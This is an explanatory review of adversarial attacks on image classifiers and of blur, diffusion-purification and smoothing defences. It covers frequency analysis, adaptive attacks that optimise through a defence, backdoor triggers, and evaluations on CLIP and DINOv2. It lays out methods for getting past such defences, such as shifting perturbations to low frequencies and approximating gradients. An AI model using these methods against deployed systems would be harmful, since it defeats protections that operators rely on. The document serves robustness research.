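# Blurring, Diffusion Purification and Randomised Smoothing as Defences Against Visual Attacks, and the Low-Frequency and Semantic Changes They Miss

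## Visual attacks and defences that treat the image

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that assigns a label such as "panda" or "stop sign" to a picture based on its pixel values. An attacker can often cause a wrong label by altering the picture in ways that a person would overlook. Blurring, diffusion purification and randomised smoothing are defences that treat the picture before it reaches the classifier and leave the classifier unchanged. The usual case for all three is based on the idea that an attack adds fine noise to an image whose meaning lies in its larger shapes.

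### How a small change alters a label

The perturbation is the pixel-by-pixel difference between the attacked image and the original. An adversarial example is an attacked image that is very close to a natural one but still gets a wrong label. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) uses the field's standard example, in which a network labels a photograph "panda" but gives a different label to a copy that people cannot distinguish from the original.

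Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, described the effect in deep networks and gave a method for producing it. They searched for the smallest perturbation that makes the classifier return a chosen label while keeping every pixel in its valid range. Perturbations found this way were far more damaging than random noise. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 1, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1, made handwritten digits hardly readable, but the network still classified 51% of them correctly. Optimised perturbations about a sixteenth of that size reduced accuracy to zero.

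*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains why such small changes can fool a classifier. Suppose the classifier's score is a weighted sum of *n* pixel values, with weights of average size *m*. The attacker raises each pixel by a tiny amount ε if its weight is positive and lowers it by ε if its weight is negative. Every change adds to the score, which rises by ε × *m* × *n* in total. With 150,000 pixel values, an average weight size of 0.01 and ε = 0.007, the score rises by 10.5, although no pixel has changed visibly.

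Many real networks behave much like weighted totals over small changes to the input. The attacker therefore computes the gradient, the rate at which the model's error changes as each pixel changes, and moves every pixel by ε in the direction that increases the error. Goodfellow and his co-authors used ε = 0.007, about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image can record, to change the label that the image classifier GoogLeNet gave to a photograph. Later attacks repeat the step many times and, after each one, bring the perturbation back within a size limit if it has exceeded it. The standard version is projected gradient descent (PGD).

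### Two ways to measure size

A norm-bounded attack must keep its perturbation below a set size, usually measured by the ℓ∞ or ℓ2 norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any pixel value. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the perturbation, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If an attacker alters only two pixels, by 3 and 4 grey levels, the ℓ∞ norm is 4 and the ℓ2 norm is √(9 + 16) = 5.

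The ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms can rank changes to a full photograph very differently. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Changing every value by 8/255, a common ℓ∞ limit in experiments on small images, gives an ℓ2 norm of about 12.2. Changing a single value from 0 to 1 gives an ℓ2 norm of only 1, but the largest possible ℓ∞ norm.

Neither norm measures the pattern of a change. Brightening a whole picture by eight grey levels and speckling it at random with plus or minus eight levels give the same ℓ2 norm and the same ℓ∞ norm, as long as no pixel hits the end of its range. The two changes look quite different, and blurring removes much of the speckle but leaves the brightening.

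### Attacks at the time of use, and backdoors

The attacks described so far change the image after the model has been trained. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) call this evasion in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants a link between a trigger and an output during training, then presents the trigger later. In the first published example, from 2017, the attackers added a small patch to some of the training images and changed the labels of those images to a target class. The trained network then gave the target label to images with the patch.

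Backdoor attacks matter for defences that treat images because the attacker does not have to find a weakness the model already has. The trigger can be large, plainly visible or quite ordinary, provided that training has linked it to the output. However, the attacker needs some control over the training process as well as the later picture.

### What the attacker knows

A *white-box* attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its architecture and parameters. A *black-box* attacker can at most send it images and read the outputs, and "grey-box" covers the cases in between. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) treats knowledge of the defence separately. Its weakest attacker knows the model but doesn't know that a defence is in place, while its strongest has full knowledge of both. An intermediate attacker knows the type of defence and how it was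 trained, but has to practise on a substitute they build themselves. This can work because adversarial examples often transfer from one network to another. An attacker who knows neither the model nor the defence can still rely on transfer or repeated queries.

One defence that Carlini and Wagner examined was a network trained to flag adversarial examples. On handwritten digits, it flagged 98.5% of the examples made without knowledge of it, but stopped none of those made by an attacker with full knowledge of it. Evading the network increased the average ℓ2 length of the perturbations only from 2.05 to 2.26. Robust accuracy, the share of inputs still classified correctly under attack, therefore means little unless we know which attack was used and what the attacker knew about the defence.

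### Coarse and fine: spatial frequency

Spatial frequency measures how fast brightness varies across an image, in cycles per pixel. Brightness changes slowly across a clear sky, which is mostly low-frequency, and every few pixels across grass or knitted wool, which have more high-frequency content. The highest frequency a row of pixels can represent is 0.5, as in a checkerboard with squares one pixel wide, where each cycle takes two pixels. Sharp edges contain both low and high frequencies. A portrait reduced to its low frequencies looks like a face behind frosted glass, a pale oval with dark smudges for eyes, while one reduced to its high frequencies shows only thin outlines and skin texture on flat grey.

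The Fourier transform and the related discrete cosine transform, which JPEG compression uses, rewrite an image as a sum of waves of different frequencies. They turn the list of pixel values into an equally long list of wave strengths, and the reverse transform restores the pixels exactly. *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (Guo, Frank and Weinberger, 2018) scales the cosine transform so that it also preserves ℓ2 length. For the earlier two-pixel perturbation (3, 4), the slow component is the sum divided by √2, about 4.95, and the fast component is the difference divided by √2, about −0.71. Their squares, 24.5 and 0.5, add up to 25, so the length is still 5.

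An attacker with an ℓ2 budget can therefore make a perturbation of the same size at any frequency. The ℓ∞ norm lacks this property, as the example above shows, where the largest entry went from 4 to 4.95. *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (2021) points out that the sign step in ℓ∞ attacks scatters some low-frequency content into high frequencies. An ℓ∞ attack aimed at one frequency band therefore leaks into others, while an ℓ2 attack can stay within the band.

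The power in photographs is concentrated at low frequencies. The power of a wave is the square of its strength, and in natural images it falls roughly as 1/*f*², where *f* is frequency, so a wave ten times finer has about a hundredth of the power. Researchers have known this pattern since at least 1987, according to *Cloud Diffusion Part 1* (2025). The exponent varies somewhat. *Multiscale Relevance of Natural Images* (2023) reports 2.0 ± 0.1 for patches of a single photograph, and *A toolbox for calculating objective image properties in aesthetics research* (2024) gives an average nearer 2.4. Fine waves outnumber coarse ones, which offsets part of the fall, but power remains strongly concentrated in the coarse waves. In an idealised image of 256 by 256 pixels that follows 1/*f*² exactly, waves at least 16 pixels long make up little more than 1% of the components but carry over half the power,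 excluding average brightness.

### The three defences and the argument they share

*Blurring* replaces each pixel with a weighted average of itself and nearby pixels. Rapid alternations between neighbouring pixels largely cancel out, while gradual changes across the image pass through.

*Diffusion purification* adds Gaussian noise to an image, changing each pixel value by an independent random amount. A diffusion model, a generative network trained to turn noisy images into clean ones, then regenerates the image. Ideally, this removes the attacker's pattern along with the noise before the classifier receives the image.

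*Randomised smoothing* classifies many copies of the image, each with fresh Gaussian noise, and returns the most frequent label. If the vote is clear enough, that label provably cannot change within some ℓ2 distance of the image, called the certified radius.

The reason for expecting such treatments to stop attacks can be set out in four premises:

1. Attacks sit at high spatial frequencies.
2. The content that the model needs sits at low ones.
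3. Removing the high frequencies, or drowning them in noise, therefore disposes of the attack and spares the content.
4. The attacker cannot move the attack to the frequencies that the treatment spares.

Gaussian noise fits the third premise because it has the same expected power at every frequency. As the noise increases, it therefore swamps a photograph's weak high-frequency components long before its strong low-frequency ones. The certified radius does not depend on any of the premises, because its proof concerns only the ℓ2 length of the perturbation.

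The first two premises have some support. Guo and his co-authors observe that the usual attack algorithms produce almost exclusively high-frequency perturbations, and that JPEG has long exploited the concentration of image content at low frequencies. But both premises need qualifying. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) tested attacks on vision-language models, which take images and text together, and found that attacks worked well whether restricted to low or high frequencies. *Disrupting Semantic and Abstract Features for Better Adversarial Transferability* (2025) cites earlier findings that high-frequency components add significantly to a classifier's accuracy, so a defence that discards them is likely to reduce accuracy on unattacked images.

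The fourth premise is the weakest. It is a claim about what an attacker is able to do, while the others describe images and the attacks made so far. Guo and his co-authors moved to low frequencies partly to get past defences that filter out high ones. Backdoor triggers can also be moved to lower frequencies. *Checkerboard* (2026) reports that strong averaging suppresses a trigger made of one-pixel squares, but that a version with two-pixel squares holds up much better. *DefenseSplat* (2026), which proposes a frequency filter to protect the reconstruction of 3D scenes from photographs, notes that stronger attacks shift towards low frequencies. It defends filtering because very strong attacks would be visible and a filter still removes the part that remains at high frequencies. Those are fair reasons to expect partial protection against attacks that were not designed to get past the filter,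 but they give little reason to expect it against attacks that were.

Much of a perturbation may remain after a treatment and yet no longer fool the model. A perturbation may also lie outside the certified radius without changing the label, since the proof covers only perturbations within it.

### Why testers attack through the defence

In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows the finished defence and optimises through it. The demand for such tests goes back at least to around 2018, when many new defences seemed to withstand strong gradient-based attacks. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) showed that this apparent robustness often came from *obfuscated gradients*, meaning that the defence gave the attacker's search no useful slope to follow even though adversarial examples still existed.

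They used two main methods to recover the gradient. The first, *expectation over transformation*, handles defences that transform the image at random. The gradient from one random draw may be useless for the next, so the attacker averages the gradients over many draws and follows the average. Against one randomised network, ten draws per step were enough.

The second tool deals with steps that have no usable gradient, such as the rounding in JPEG compression. Call the treatment *g* and the classifier *f*. The attacker runs the image through *g* as usual, but computes the gradient as though *g* had returned its input unchanged:

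∇*f*(*g*(*x*)) ≈ ∇*f*, evaluated at the treated image *g*(*x*)

The substitution is reasonable because a good treatment changes its input only slightly. Each step is slightly wrong, but the errors matter little over many steps. The general method, which allows other simple stand-ins for *g*, is called *backward pass differentiable approximation*.

Athalye and his co-authors took nine defences from a single conference, ICLR 2018, all of which claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The new attacks broke six of those completely and one partly, under the limits that each defence's own makers had set. Of the six that broke completely, three treated the image in ways that resemble the defences at issue here:

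| Defence | Treatment | Robust accuracy its makers reported | Under the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input transformations | Cropping, JPEG compression, patching from clean images and others | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing | Random rescaling and padding | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Moving the image towards a likelier one with a generative model | 46% | 9% |

PixelDefend and Defense-GAN are forerunners of diffusion purification. Attackers only partly broke Defense-GAN, succeeding 45% of the time. They also found adversarial examples among the images that its generator could produce. Even a perfect purifier of that design would have left these images unchanged, so the weakness did not lie only in the gradients.

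Adversarial training, which trains the model on attacked images with their correct labels, held up in the same study, with 47% robust accuracy. But surviving an attack doesn't prove that a defence works, because the attack may have been a poor one, whereas one working attack is enough to refute it. Athalye and his co-authors listed five warning signs of obfuscated gradients, such as a one-step attack that beats a many-step attack. Other researchers began to treat the absence of these signs as enough to show that a defence was sound. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) argued that the list is not reliable enough for that. Vassilev and his co-authors still describe a history of defences that pass weak tests and then break under stronger ones.

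The three defences differ in how much work an adaptive attack takes. A blur is differentiable, so the attacker can compute gradients directly through it. Randomised smoothing requires the attacker to average over the noise. Purification is usually random too, and it runs a network many times in sequence, which can make gradients vanish or explode. This makes it the easiest of the three to test with attacks that are too weak.

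## Gaussian blur and what it removes

Blurring is the simplest of the three defences, and a short formula gives its effect on any perturbation. The effect depends on the perturbation's frequency, not on whether it is structural or semantic, although discussions of attacks often treat "low-frequency", "structural" and "semantic" as near-synonyms.

### How the filter works

A Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours. The weights follow a bell curve and add up to 1. A pixel at distance *d* gets a weight proportional to exp(−*d*²/2σ²), where σ, in pixels, sets the width of the curve. With σ = 1, a pixel's own value makes up about 16% of the average and each of its four direct neighbours about 10%, while a pixel five steps away contributes almost nothing. Applying the same weights at every position is called a *convolution*, and the set of weights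 is its *kernel*.

Convolution acts on each wave in an image separately. A wave comes out of a Gaussian blur with the same frequency and in the same place, only weaker. The factor by which it shrinks is the filter's *frequency response*:

*H*(*f*) = exp(−2π²σ²|*f*|²)

Here σ is in pixels and *f* in cycles per pixel, and |*f*|² is the sum of the squared horizontal and vertical frequencies. In a checkerboard of one-pixel squares, brightness goes through half a cycle per pixel both across and down, so |*f*|² = 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. With σ = 1 the exponent is −2π² × 0.5 = −9.87, and the checkerboard keeps exp(−9.87), about 0.00005, of its amplitude. Coarser patterns do much better:

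| Pattern | Share of amplitude kept, σ = 1 | Share kept, σ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| One-pixel checkerboard | 0.00005 | practically 0 |
| Stripes of period 4 pixels | 0.29 | 0.00002 |
| Stripes of period 8 pixels | 0.73 | 0.06 |
| Stripes of period 16 pixels | 0.93 | 0.50 |
| Stripes of period 32 pixels | 0.98 | 0.84 |

A wave keeps half its amplitude when its period is about 5.3 times σ. Real programs depart slightly from the formula because they sample the bell curve only at whole pixels. With this sampling, the checkerboard keeps about 0.0002 of its amplitude at σ = 1, which still disappears when the program rounds to whole grey levels.

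Gaussian blur is linear, so blurring an attacked image gives the blurred original plus the blurred perturbation. At each frequency, the blur shrinks both by the same factor, so their ratio does not change. Blurring can therefore help only if the attack relies on higher frequencies than the model needs.

An attacker can make up for the loss by starting with a stronger pattern. For stripes of period 4 to have a strength of 4 grey levels after a blur with σ = 1, they need about 14 levels beforehand. The checkerboard would need 80,000, but pixel values only go up to 255. Attackers therefore can't make fine perturbations strong enough to survive the blur, while coarse ones need to be only slightly stronger than before.

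An attacker who optimises through the blur can find changes that survive it without working out in advance what they are. Because the kernel is symmetric, the gradient for the original pixels is the classifier's own gradient with the same blur applied. The blur removes most of the gradient's fine components, so the search moves towards coarser changes, although the sign step of an ℓ∞ attack puts some fine content back.

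### Low-frequency, structural and semantic changes

The formula sorts perturbations only by the frequency of their pixel differences. Whether a change alters shapes or positions, and whether anyone would recognise it as something, are separate matters. Four examples show how the properties come apart:

| Change | Low-frequency? | Structural? | Semantic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad brightness gradient | Yes | No | No |
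| Plain square with sharp edges | Partly | Yes | No |
| Small printed word | Mostly not | Yes | Yes |
| Smooth warp | The displacement is, the pixel differences mostly are not | Yes | No |

Suppose an attacker darkens the left edge of a photograph by 10 grey levels, brightens the right edge by 10 and shades evenly in between. Gaussian blur leaves this brightness gradient unchanged for any value of σ, except for small changes near the image borders. On an even ramp, the higher values on one side of a pixel exactly offset the lower values on the other, so the average equals the pixel's own value. The gradient survives the blur even though it moves no object and adds nothing recognisable to the image.

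A square 40 pixels wide and 20 levels brighter than its surroundings has a flat interior, made up mostly of low frequencies, and sharp edges, which contain many frequencies. A blur with σ = 1 turns each edge into a ramp about 3 pixels wide and leaves most of the interior at full strength. The square keeps about 95% of its energy, measured as the sum of squared pixel differences from the surroundings. With the same blur, a square 4 pixels wide keeps about half.

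Gaussian blur at σ = 1 turns a small printed word into a grey smudge if its strokes and the gaps between them are one pixel wide, because the pattern keeps only about 1% of its contrast. With strokes and gaps of 2 pixels, the pattern keeps 29% of the contrast at its main spatial frequency, which leaves the word faint but perhaps readable. At 16 pixels it keeps 98%. The word means the same at all three sizes, so whether it survives depends on how large the attacker prints it. This is also true when the word is a backdoor trigger.

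A smooth warp shifts parts of the image by slowly varying amounts. If it shifts an edge by 2 pixels, and the regions on either side differ by 100 grey levels, the pixel difference is a strip 2 pixels wide and 100 levels strong, with zero difference in the flat regions around it. A slowly varying shift therefore produces a perturbation made of thin lines. A blur with σ = 1 removes about half the energy of such a strip, but the edge stays 2 pixels from its original position because blurring softens an edge without moving it. A tester who measured only the remaining perturbation would overestimate how much of the attack the blur had undone.

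Whether any of these four changes would fool a particular classifier depends on which features the classifier has learned to use, and that can't be worked out from the formula.

### Early filters and how attackers got past them

In *Feature Squeezing*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) tested smoothing alongside reducing the number of colour levels. Their main smoothing filter was a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value in a small window. This removes isolated bright or dark pixels and keeps the edges of objects fairly sharp. The filter isn't linear, so the formula above does not apply.

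Median filtering worked well against attackers who did not know about it. On CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 by 32 pixel photographs, the undefended network classified 2% of the attacked images correctly, averaged over eleven attacks. A median filter with a 2 by 2 pixel window raised this to 77% but lowered accuracy on unattacked images by 5.5 percentage points. On the larger photographs of ImageNet, average accuracy over nine attacks rose from 3% to 68%, while accuracy on unattacked images fell by 4.3 points.

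These averages combine very different results. On ImageNet, accuracy with the filter was 85% under attacks that change a few pixels drastically, which is the kind of damage a median filter repairs. It was only 22% under the one-step gradient attack of Goodfellow and his co-authors, which changes nearly every pixel slightly.

Xu and colleagues did not recommend using any of their filters alone as a defence. One of their colour filters, for example, reduces every pixel to black or white. They pointed out that an attacker who knows about the filter can set each pixel to 0.49 or 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1. The image then looks uniformly grey to a person, but the filter turns it into any black-and-white picture the attacker chooses.

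"Feature Squeezing: Detecting Adversarial Examples in Deep Neural Networks" proposes a detector that compares the model's class probabilities for the original image with those for several filtered copies. The detector rejects the image if the largest difference exceeds a threshold, which is set so that no more than about 5% of ordinary images are rejected. It caught 98% of successful attacks on handwritten digits and about 85% on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

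Such a detector raises an alarm when the model's outputs for the original and the filtered copies disagree. It therefore misses a change that survives every filter and fools the model both before and after filtering. None of the eleven attacks tested was limited to low frequencies, so the results provide little evidence about this case.

*Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) reports that stronger settings of existing attacks also readily got past the joint detector, with little visible distortion. Xu and his co-authors had argued that raising the strength might make images unrecognisable, but evidently the attacks could succeed before that point. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, describes feature squeezing as effective against static attackers, those who do not adapt to the defence.

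In *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017) tried five treatments on ImageNet: cropping and rescaling, reducing the number of colour levels, JPEG compression, total variance minimisation and image quilting. Total variance minimisation comes closest to a blur. It discards a random half of the pixels and reconstructs the image with the least fine-scale variation that fits the rest. Quilting rebuilds the picture from 5-by-5-pixel patches from a database of a million clean ones. None of the attacker's pixels remain, but the attacked image still determines which patches the program picks.

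"Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations" first tested image treatments on a network that scored 76% on clean images, against attackers who knew the network but not the treatment. Averaging the predictions over 30 random crops gave 40–60% accuracy, while total variance minimisation and quilting gave 30–40%. Training the network on treated images as well improved the results. The best version stopped 60% of attacks by people who knew the model and 90% by people who did not.

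Guo and colleagues attributed this strength to the randomness of the treatments and to their lack of a usable gradient. Athalye and colleagues overcame both obstacles with the methods described in the previous section, reducing accuracy to zero. *Opportunities and Challenges in Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness* (2020) describes another method, in which an attacker trains a neural network to approximate the treatment and uses that network's gradient. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) presents these transformations as examples of gradient obfuscation, which a Gaussian blur does not provide.

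### Dithering followed by blur

Blur has nevertheless returned as a defence, partly because many systems now rely on large vision models that their operators cannot easily retrain. *Dithering Defense* (Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues, 2026) places a two-step filter in front of DINOv2, a general-purpose vision model that supplies image features for many tasks.

The program first reduces each colour channel to a few levels by Floyd–Steinberg dithering. It rounds each pixel in turn to the nearest permitted level and passes the rounding error on to neighbours it has not yet reached. A mid-grey area becomes a speckle of lighter and darker dots whose average is roughly the original grey. A Gaussian blur with σ = 3 and a 9 × 9 pixel kernel then smooths out the speckle.

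That kernel ends 4 pixels from its centre, where the bell curve is still at 41% of its peak, so the blur is weaker than its σ suggests. By calculation from its weights, the kernel keeps 0.67 of the amplitude of stripes with a period of 16 pixels, and 0.91 for a period of 32 pixels. The full Gaussian would keep 0.50 and 0.84.

The attacks could change each pixel value by at most 3/255. Besides ordinary PGD, Belousov and his co-authors used the Structure Invariant Attack (SIA), which applies random resizing, rotation, noise and other changes to blocks of the image and averages the gradients, so that the perturbation survives processing. They also ran an informed version of SIA that simulates the dithering. These are the classification accuracies, in per cent, with three levels per colour channel:

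| Defence | Clean | PGD | SIA | Informed SIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.9 | 0.0 | 0.4 | – |
| Blur alone | 90.8 | 88.6 | 69.7 | 67.4 |
| Dithering alone | 91.7 | 87.8 | 75.2 | 69.3 |
| Dithering and blur | 90.8 | 89.0 | 79.6 | 77.3 |
| Strong diffusion denoising | 80.6 | 79.4 | 79.4 | 78.0 |

Against PGD, blur provides almost all the protection, and dithering adds less than half a point. Against SIA, combining the two gains about ten points over blur alone. The combination roughly matches the diffusion method and reduces accuracy on clean images far less.

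Blurring reduces accuracy on unattacked images more when the task needs detail. When Belousov and colleagues applied the same filter to the inputs of PaliGemma, a model that answers questions about images, accuracy on unattacked images fell from 72.7% to 56.8% for questions with numerical answers, but by only about 5 points for yes-or-no questions. For the largest DINOv2 model they tried, adding the blur to dithering even reduced robustness, lowering the score on an image-retrieval task under SIA from 88.9 to 83.2 out of 100.

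The informed attack lowers the combined defence's accuracy by only 2.2 points, which Belousov and his co-authors take as evidence of resilience. But as they describe the procedure, their attacker simulates the dithering and not the blur that follows. In the "blur alone" row, the attacker therefore simulates dithering that the defence doesn't use and omits the blur. Some attack settings were also plainly poor. Dithering the image at every step of the attack raised accuracy on the undefended model from 0.4% to 91.6%. They report the defence's worst result over ten settings, which helps, but all ten attacks leave out the blur, so even the strongest may be weak.

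Belousov and his co-authors tested no attack restricted to low frequencies. Dithering roughly preserves local averages and the blur preserves gradual variation, so a broad perturbation should largely survive both steps. With blur alone, accuracy falls from 88.6% under PGD to 69.7% under SIA at the same size limit. This would be consistent with SIA producing coarser patterns, but the study did not measure the frequencies of the perturbations. It remains unknown whether a broad pattern limited to 3/255 could fool DINOv2.

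### Steering CLIP towards a blurred image

CLIP is a model that turns images and phrases into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and places matching pairs close together. It classifies a photograph by finding the phrase with the nearest embedding, such as "a photo of a dog". In *Contrastive Spectral Rectification*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a blurred copy of the image to guide a repair but do not pass that copy to the classifier.

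Their starting point is an observation about 1,000 ImageNet photographs. When they removed more and more of the fine content, the embeddings of ordinary images changed slowly, even with random noise added. The embeddings of attacked images changed abruptly. The defence uses this difference in three steps:

1. Filter the image *x* to get a blurred copy *b*, and compare their embeddings, *E*(*x*) and *E*(*b*). If the cosine similarity is at least 0.85, treat the image as benign and return it unchanged.
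2. Otherwise, look for a small correction δ, at most 4/255 per pixel value, that makes this score as large as possible: sim(*E*(*x* + δ), *E*(*b*)) − λ · sim(*E*(*x* + δ), *E*(*x*)). The first term pulls the embedding towards that of the blurred copy. The second, with weight λ, pushes it away from that of the image as received.
3. Take three gradient steps and return the corrected image with the highest score.

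The filter has a radius of 40 in frequency units. Under the usual convention for such filters, and with CLIP's standard input of 224 by 224 pixels, this is a light blur with σ of about 0.9 pixels. An image that passes the first step keeps all its detail, which explains why the defence reduces clean accuracy only slightly.

With the full method, average clean accuracy over 16 datasets fell only from 63.6% to 62.9%. Under PGD with a limit of 1/255, its average accuracy was 58.1%, compared with 34.5% for plain low-pass filtering and about 1% with no defence. The gap widened under a stronger attack with a limit of 4/255. On datasets of closely related categories, such as pet breeds or car models, plain filtering gave 8.2% and the full method 60.3%.

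On the scene datasets, accuracy was 39.8% on clean images and 43.8% on the same kind of images under PGD at 4/255. Results like this seem too good for a method that only removes an attack. Nie and colleagues suggest that adversarial examples carry information about the model's decision boundary, which the repair exploits. This is plausible, because an attack that pushes an image away from its true label also shows the direction back. If so, part of the success depends on how the attacker chose the perturbation. On ImageNet, accuracy was about 60% when the attack pushed the image away from the phrase for its true label, but only 45–47% when it pushed the image towards the phrase for a chosen wrong label.

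Nie and his co-authors examined low-frequency attacks, but on CLIP without the defence. An attack confined to low frequencies needed a perturbation limit of about 16/255 to do as much damage as a high-frequency attack did at 2/255, and it left visible wavy patterns. That is a disadvantage for an attacker who has to stay unnoticed. But the comparison assumes that the attacker could use the smaller high-frequency perturbation instead, which the defence is designed to prevent.

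An attack on colour comes closest to testing the full defence against low-frequency changes. It adjusts curves that map each red, green and blue value to a new one, and applies them across the whole picture. Areas of similar colour shift together, so most of the change is as coarse as the picture itself. Accuracy under this attack was 3.7% with the defence and 2.2% without it. Nie and his co-authors explain that the misleading colours survive the filter and remain in the blurred copy, which then guides the repair towards the wrong target. They acknowledge that the method depends on attacks using middle and high frequencies.

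A visible patch of 32 by 32 pixels in the corner was much less effective, leaving 57.3% accuracy. They attribute this to low-pass filtering, which they say largely suppresses such a confined signal. However, a light blur leaves the body of a region that size in place, as the square in the earlier example shows. It can remove fine texture inside the patch, but an attacker who knew of the filter could draw the patch with coarser shapes.

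All the reported attacks target CLIP itself, without optimising through the repair or its first step. An attacker who optimised through either could aim for an image whose embeddings before and after blurring are both close to the same wrong phrase. The similarity between the two embeddings would then exceed 0.85, and the defence would pass the image to CLIP unchanged.

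## Whether adversarial perturbations are high-frequency

A plain blur and the repair method of Nie and colleagues both rely on attacks acting through fine detail. The idea that attacks are high-frequency can mean three different things:

- Attacks on ordinary models tend to be high-frequency if the attacker does nothing to prevent it.
- Attacks have to be high-frequency to succeed.
- Image treatments that stop attacks do so because the attacks are high-frequency.

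Adversarial perturbations may tend to be high-frequency, but an attacker who knows this does not have to follow the tendency, and a defence may stop an attack for reasons unrelated to frequency. Claims about what perturbations are usually like, what attackers can do, and why a defence works therefore each need separate evidence.

### Where ordinary attacks put their energy

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, ran PGD on every image in a test set and averaged the spectra of the perturbations that fooled the model. For an ordinarily trained model, the perturbations were about equally strong at all frequencies. They are high-frequency only relative to photographs, which have most of their power at low frequencies.

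A perturbation whose energy is spread equally across all frequencies still has most of it in the high frequencies, because an image has more high-frequency components than low-frequency ones. Only a quarter of the components are in the lower half of the frequency range both horizontally and vertically, so a filter that kept only those would remove 75% of the perturbation's energy.

Ordinary models also use fine detail, which gives attackers a reason to change it. When Yin and colleagues trained ImageNet classifiers on images with the low frequencies removed, the classifiers still reached 50% accuracy, using detail that people could hardly see.

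To find out which frequencies a model is sensitive to, Yin and colleagues added a single wave of fixed ℓ2 length to each test image, recorded the error rate, and repeated this for every frequency. The resulting chart is called a *Fourier heat map*. Ordinary models for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies, although nobody had optimised the waves to fool them. Some waves reduced ImageNet accuracy from 76% to below 30%. Yin and colleagues concluded that an attacker who searched the low frequencies should find errors easily.

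Published findings conflict on which frequencies adversarial perturbations occupy, as *Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency* (2024) notes. The choice of dataset explains part of the conflict. *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* measures how strongly a model's top score responds to each frequency in a perturbation. The response was strongest at high frequencies for ordinary CIFAR-10 models, but at low to middle frequencies for models trained on ImageNet or its smaller version, TinyImageNet. The pattern stayed the same with a different network architecture, ℓ2 attacks and shrunken ImageNet pictures.

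In the same study, removing 90% of the components in the lowest quarter of frequencies during training reduced accuracy by about 2% on CIFAR-10, 10% on TinyImageNet and 35% on ImageNet. ImageNet models evidently depend much more on coarse content, and attacks on them also rely more on coarse changes. Most of the early experiments that made blurring and JPEG compression look promising used CIFAR-10, where attacks tend to change fine detail.

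### How training changes the spectrum

The frequencies of a perturbation depend on the model as well as the dataset. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) reports that perturbations made on a model that draws more information from low frequencies were more concentrated at those frequencies. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, found that a model's sensitivity to frequency varies with its dataset, training method and architecture.

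Adversarial training has an especially clear effect on the frequency of perturbations. Yin and colleagues found that perturbations made on an adversarially trained model had a spectrum much like that of natural images, with most of the energy at low frequencies.

Zhang, Yi and colleagues (2022) used this effect in *Low-Mid Adversarial Perturbation against Unauthorized Face Recognition System*, which aims to alter portraits so that companies cannot match them to other photographs of the same person. Websites usually compress uploaded pictures with JPEG, which weakens fine perturbations. They therefore generated the perturbations on an adversarially trained face-recognition model, and did not need to filter them.

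Zhang and colleagues also removed one frequency at a time from face images and measured how much recognition accuracy fell. When their frequency bands are converted to wavelengths in pixels, waves longer than about 11 pixels contributed most to recognition, and waves of about 6 to 11 pixels also mattered. JPEG mainly weakened waves shorter than about 4.5 pixels. To cover both useful bands, they combined the model trained against strong attacks with one trained against weaker attacks. An attacker can thus change a perturbation's spectrum by choosing a different source model, and the perturbation may still fool the target model.

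### Transformers and CLIP

Most of these measurements come from convolutional networks, which build their features from small neighbourhoods of pixels. Vision transformers cut the image into patches and relate each patch to all the others.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, compared convolutional networks and transformers by passing attacked and clean images through a low-pass filter and gradually letting in finer detail. In convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, accuracy was nearly the same on attacked and clean images when the filter kept only the coarsest detail. As the filter let in more, accuracy on attacked images rose to about 40% and then fell to zero. In transformers, accuracy was 10–20 points lower on attacked images than on clean ones even at low and middle frequencies.

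Chen and colleagues conclude that filtering out the middle and high frequencies can effectively protect convolutional networks. The 40% peak supports this only modestly, because it was the best accuracy at any cut-off and the attacks were not designed to avoid the filter. For transformers, their results suggest that low-pass filtering would remove less of an ordinary attack.

The survey *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) cites compatible evidence that vision transformers rely strongly on the phase of low-frequency waves, which is the position of each wave's peaks and troughs. They lose accuracy faster than a convolutional network when an attack disturbs phase.

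CLIP's image encoders seem to behave differently. Nie and colleagues measured how sensitive CLIP's error is to the strength of each frequency in the image, and found high sensitivity well into the middle and high frequencies. They then attacked one frequency band at a time, with the same ℓ∞ limit for each. Changes in the low bands moved the image's embedding only slightly, especially at limits below 4/255, while changes in higher bands moved it a long way. They infer that attacks on CLIP inevitably exploit the middle and high frequencies.

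The choice of bands may explain part of this difference. The example low band runs from 0 to 30. If the units are cycles across a 224-pixel image, this band contains under 6% of all waves, and a band from 30 to 60 contains three times as many. An attacker confined to the low band has fewer waves to combine, even if the model is just as sensitive to each one.

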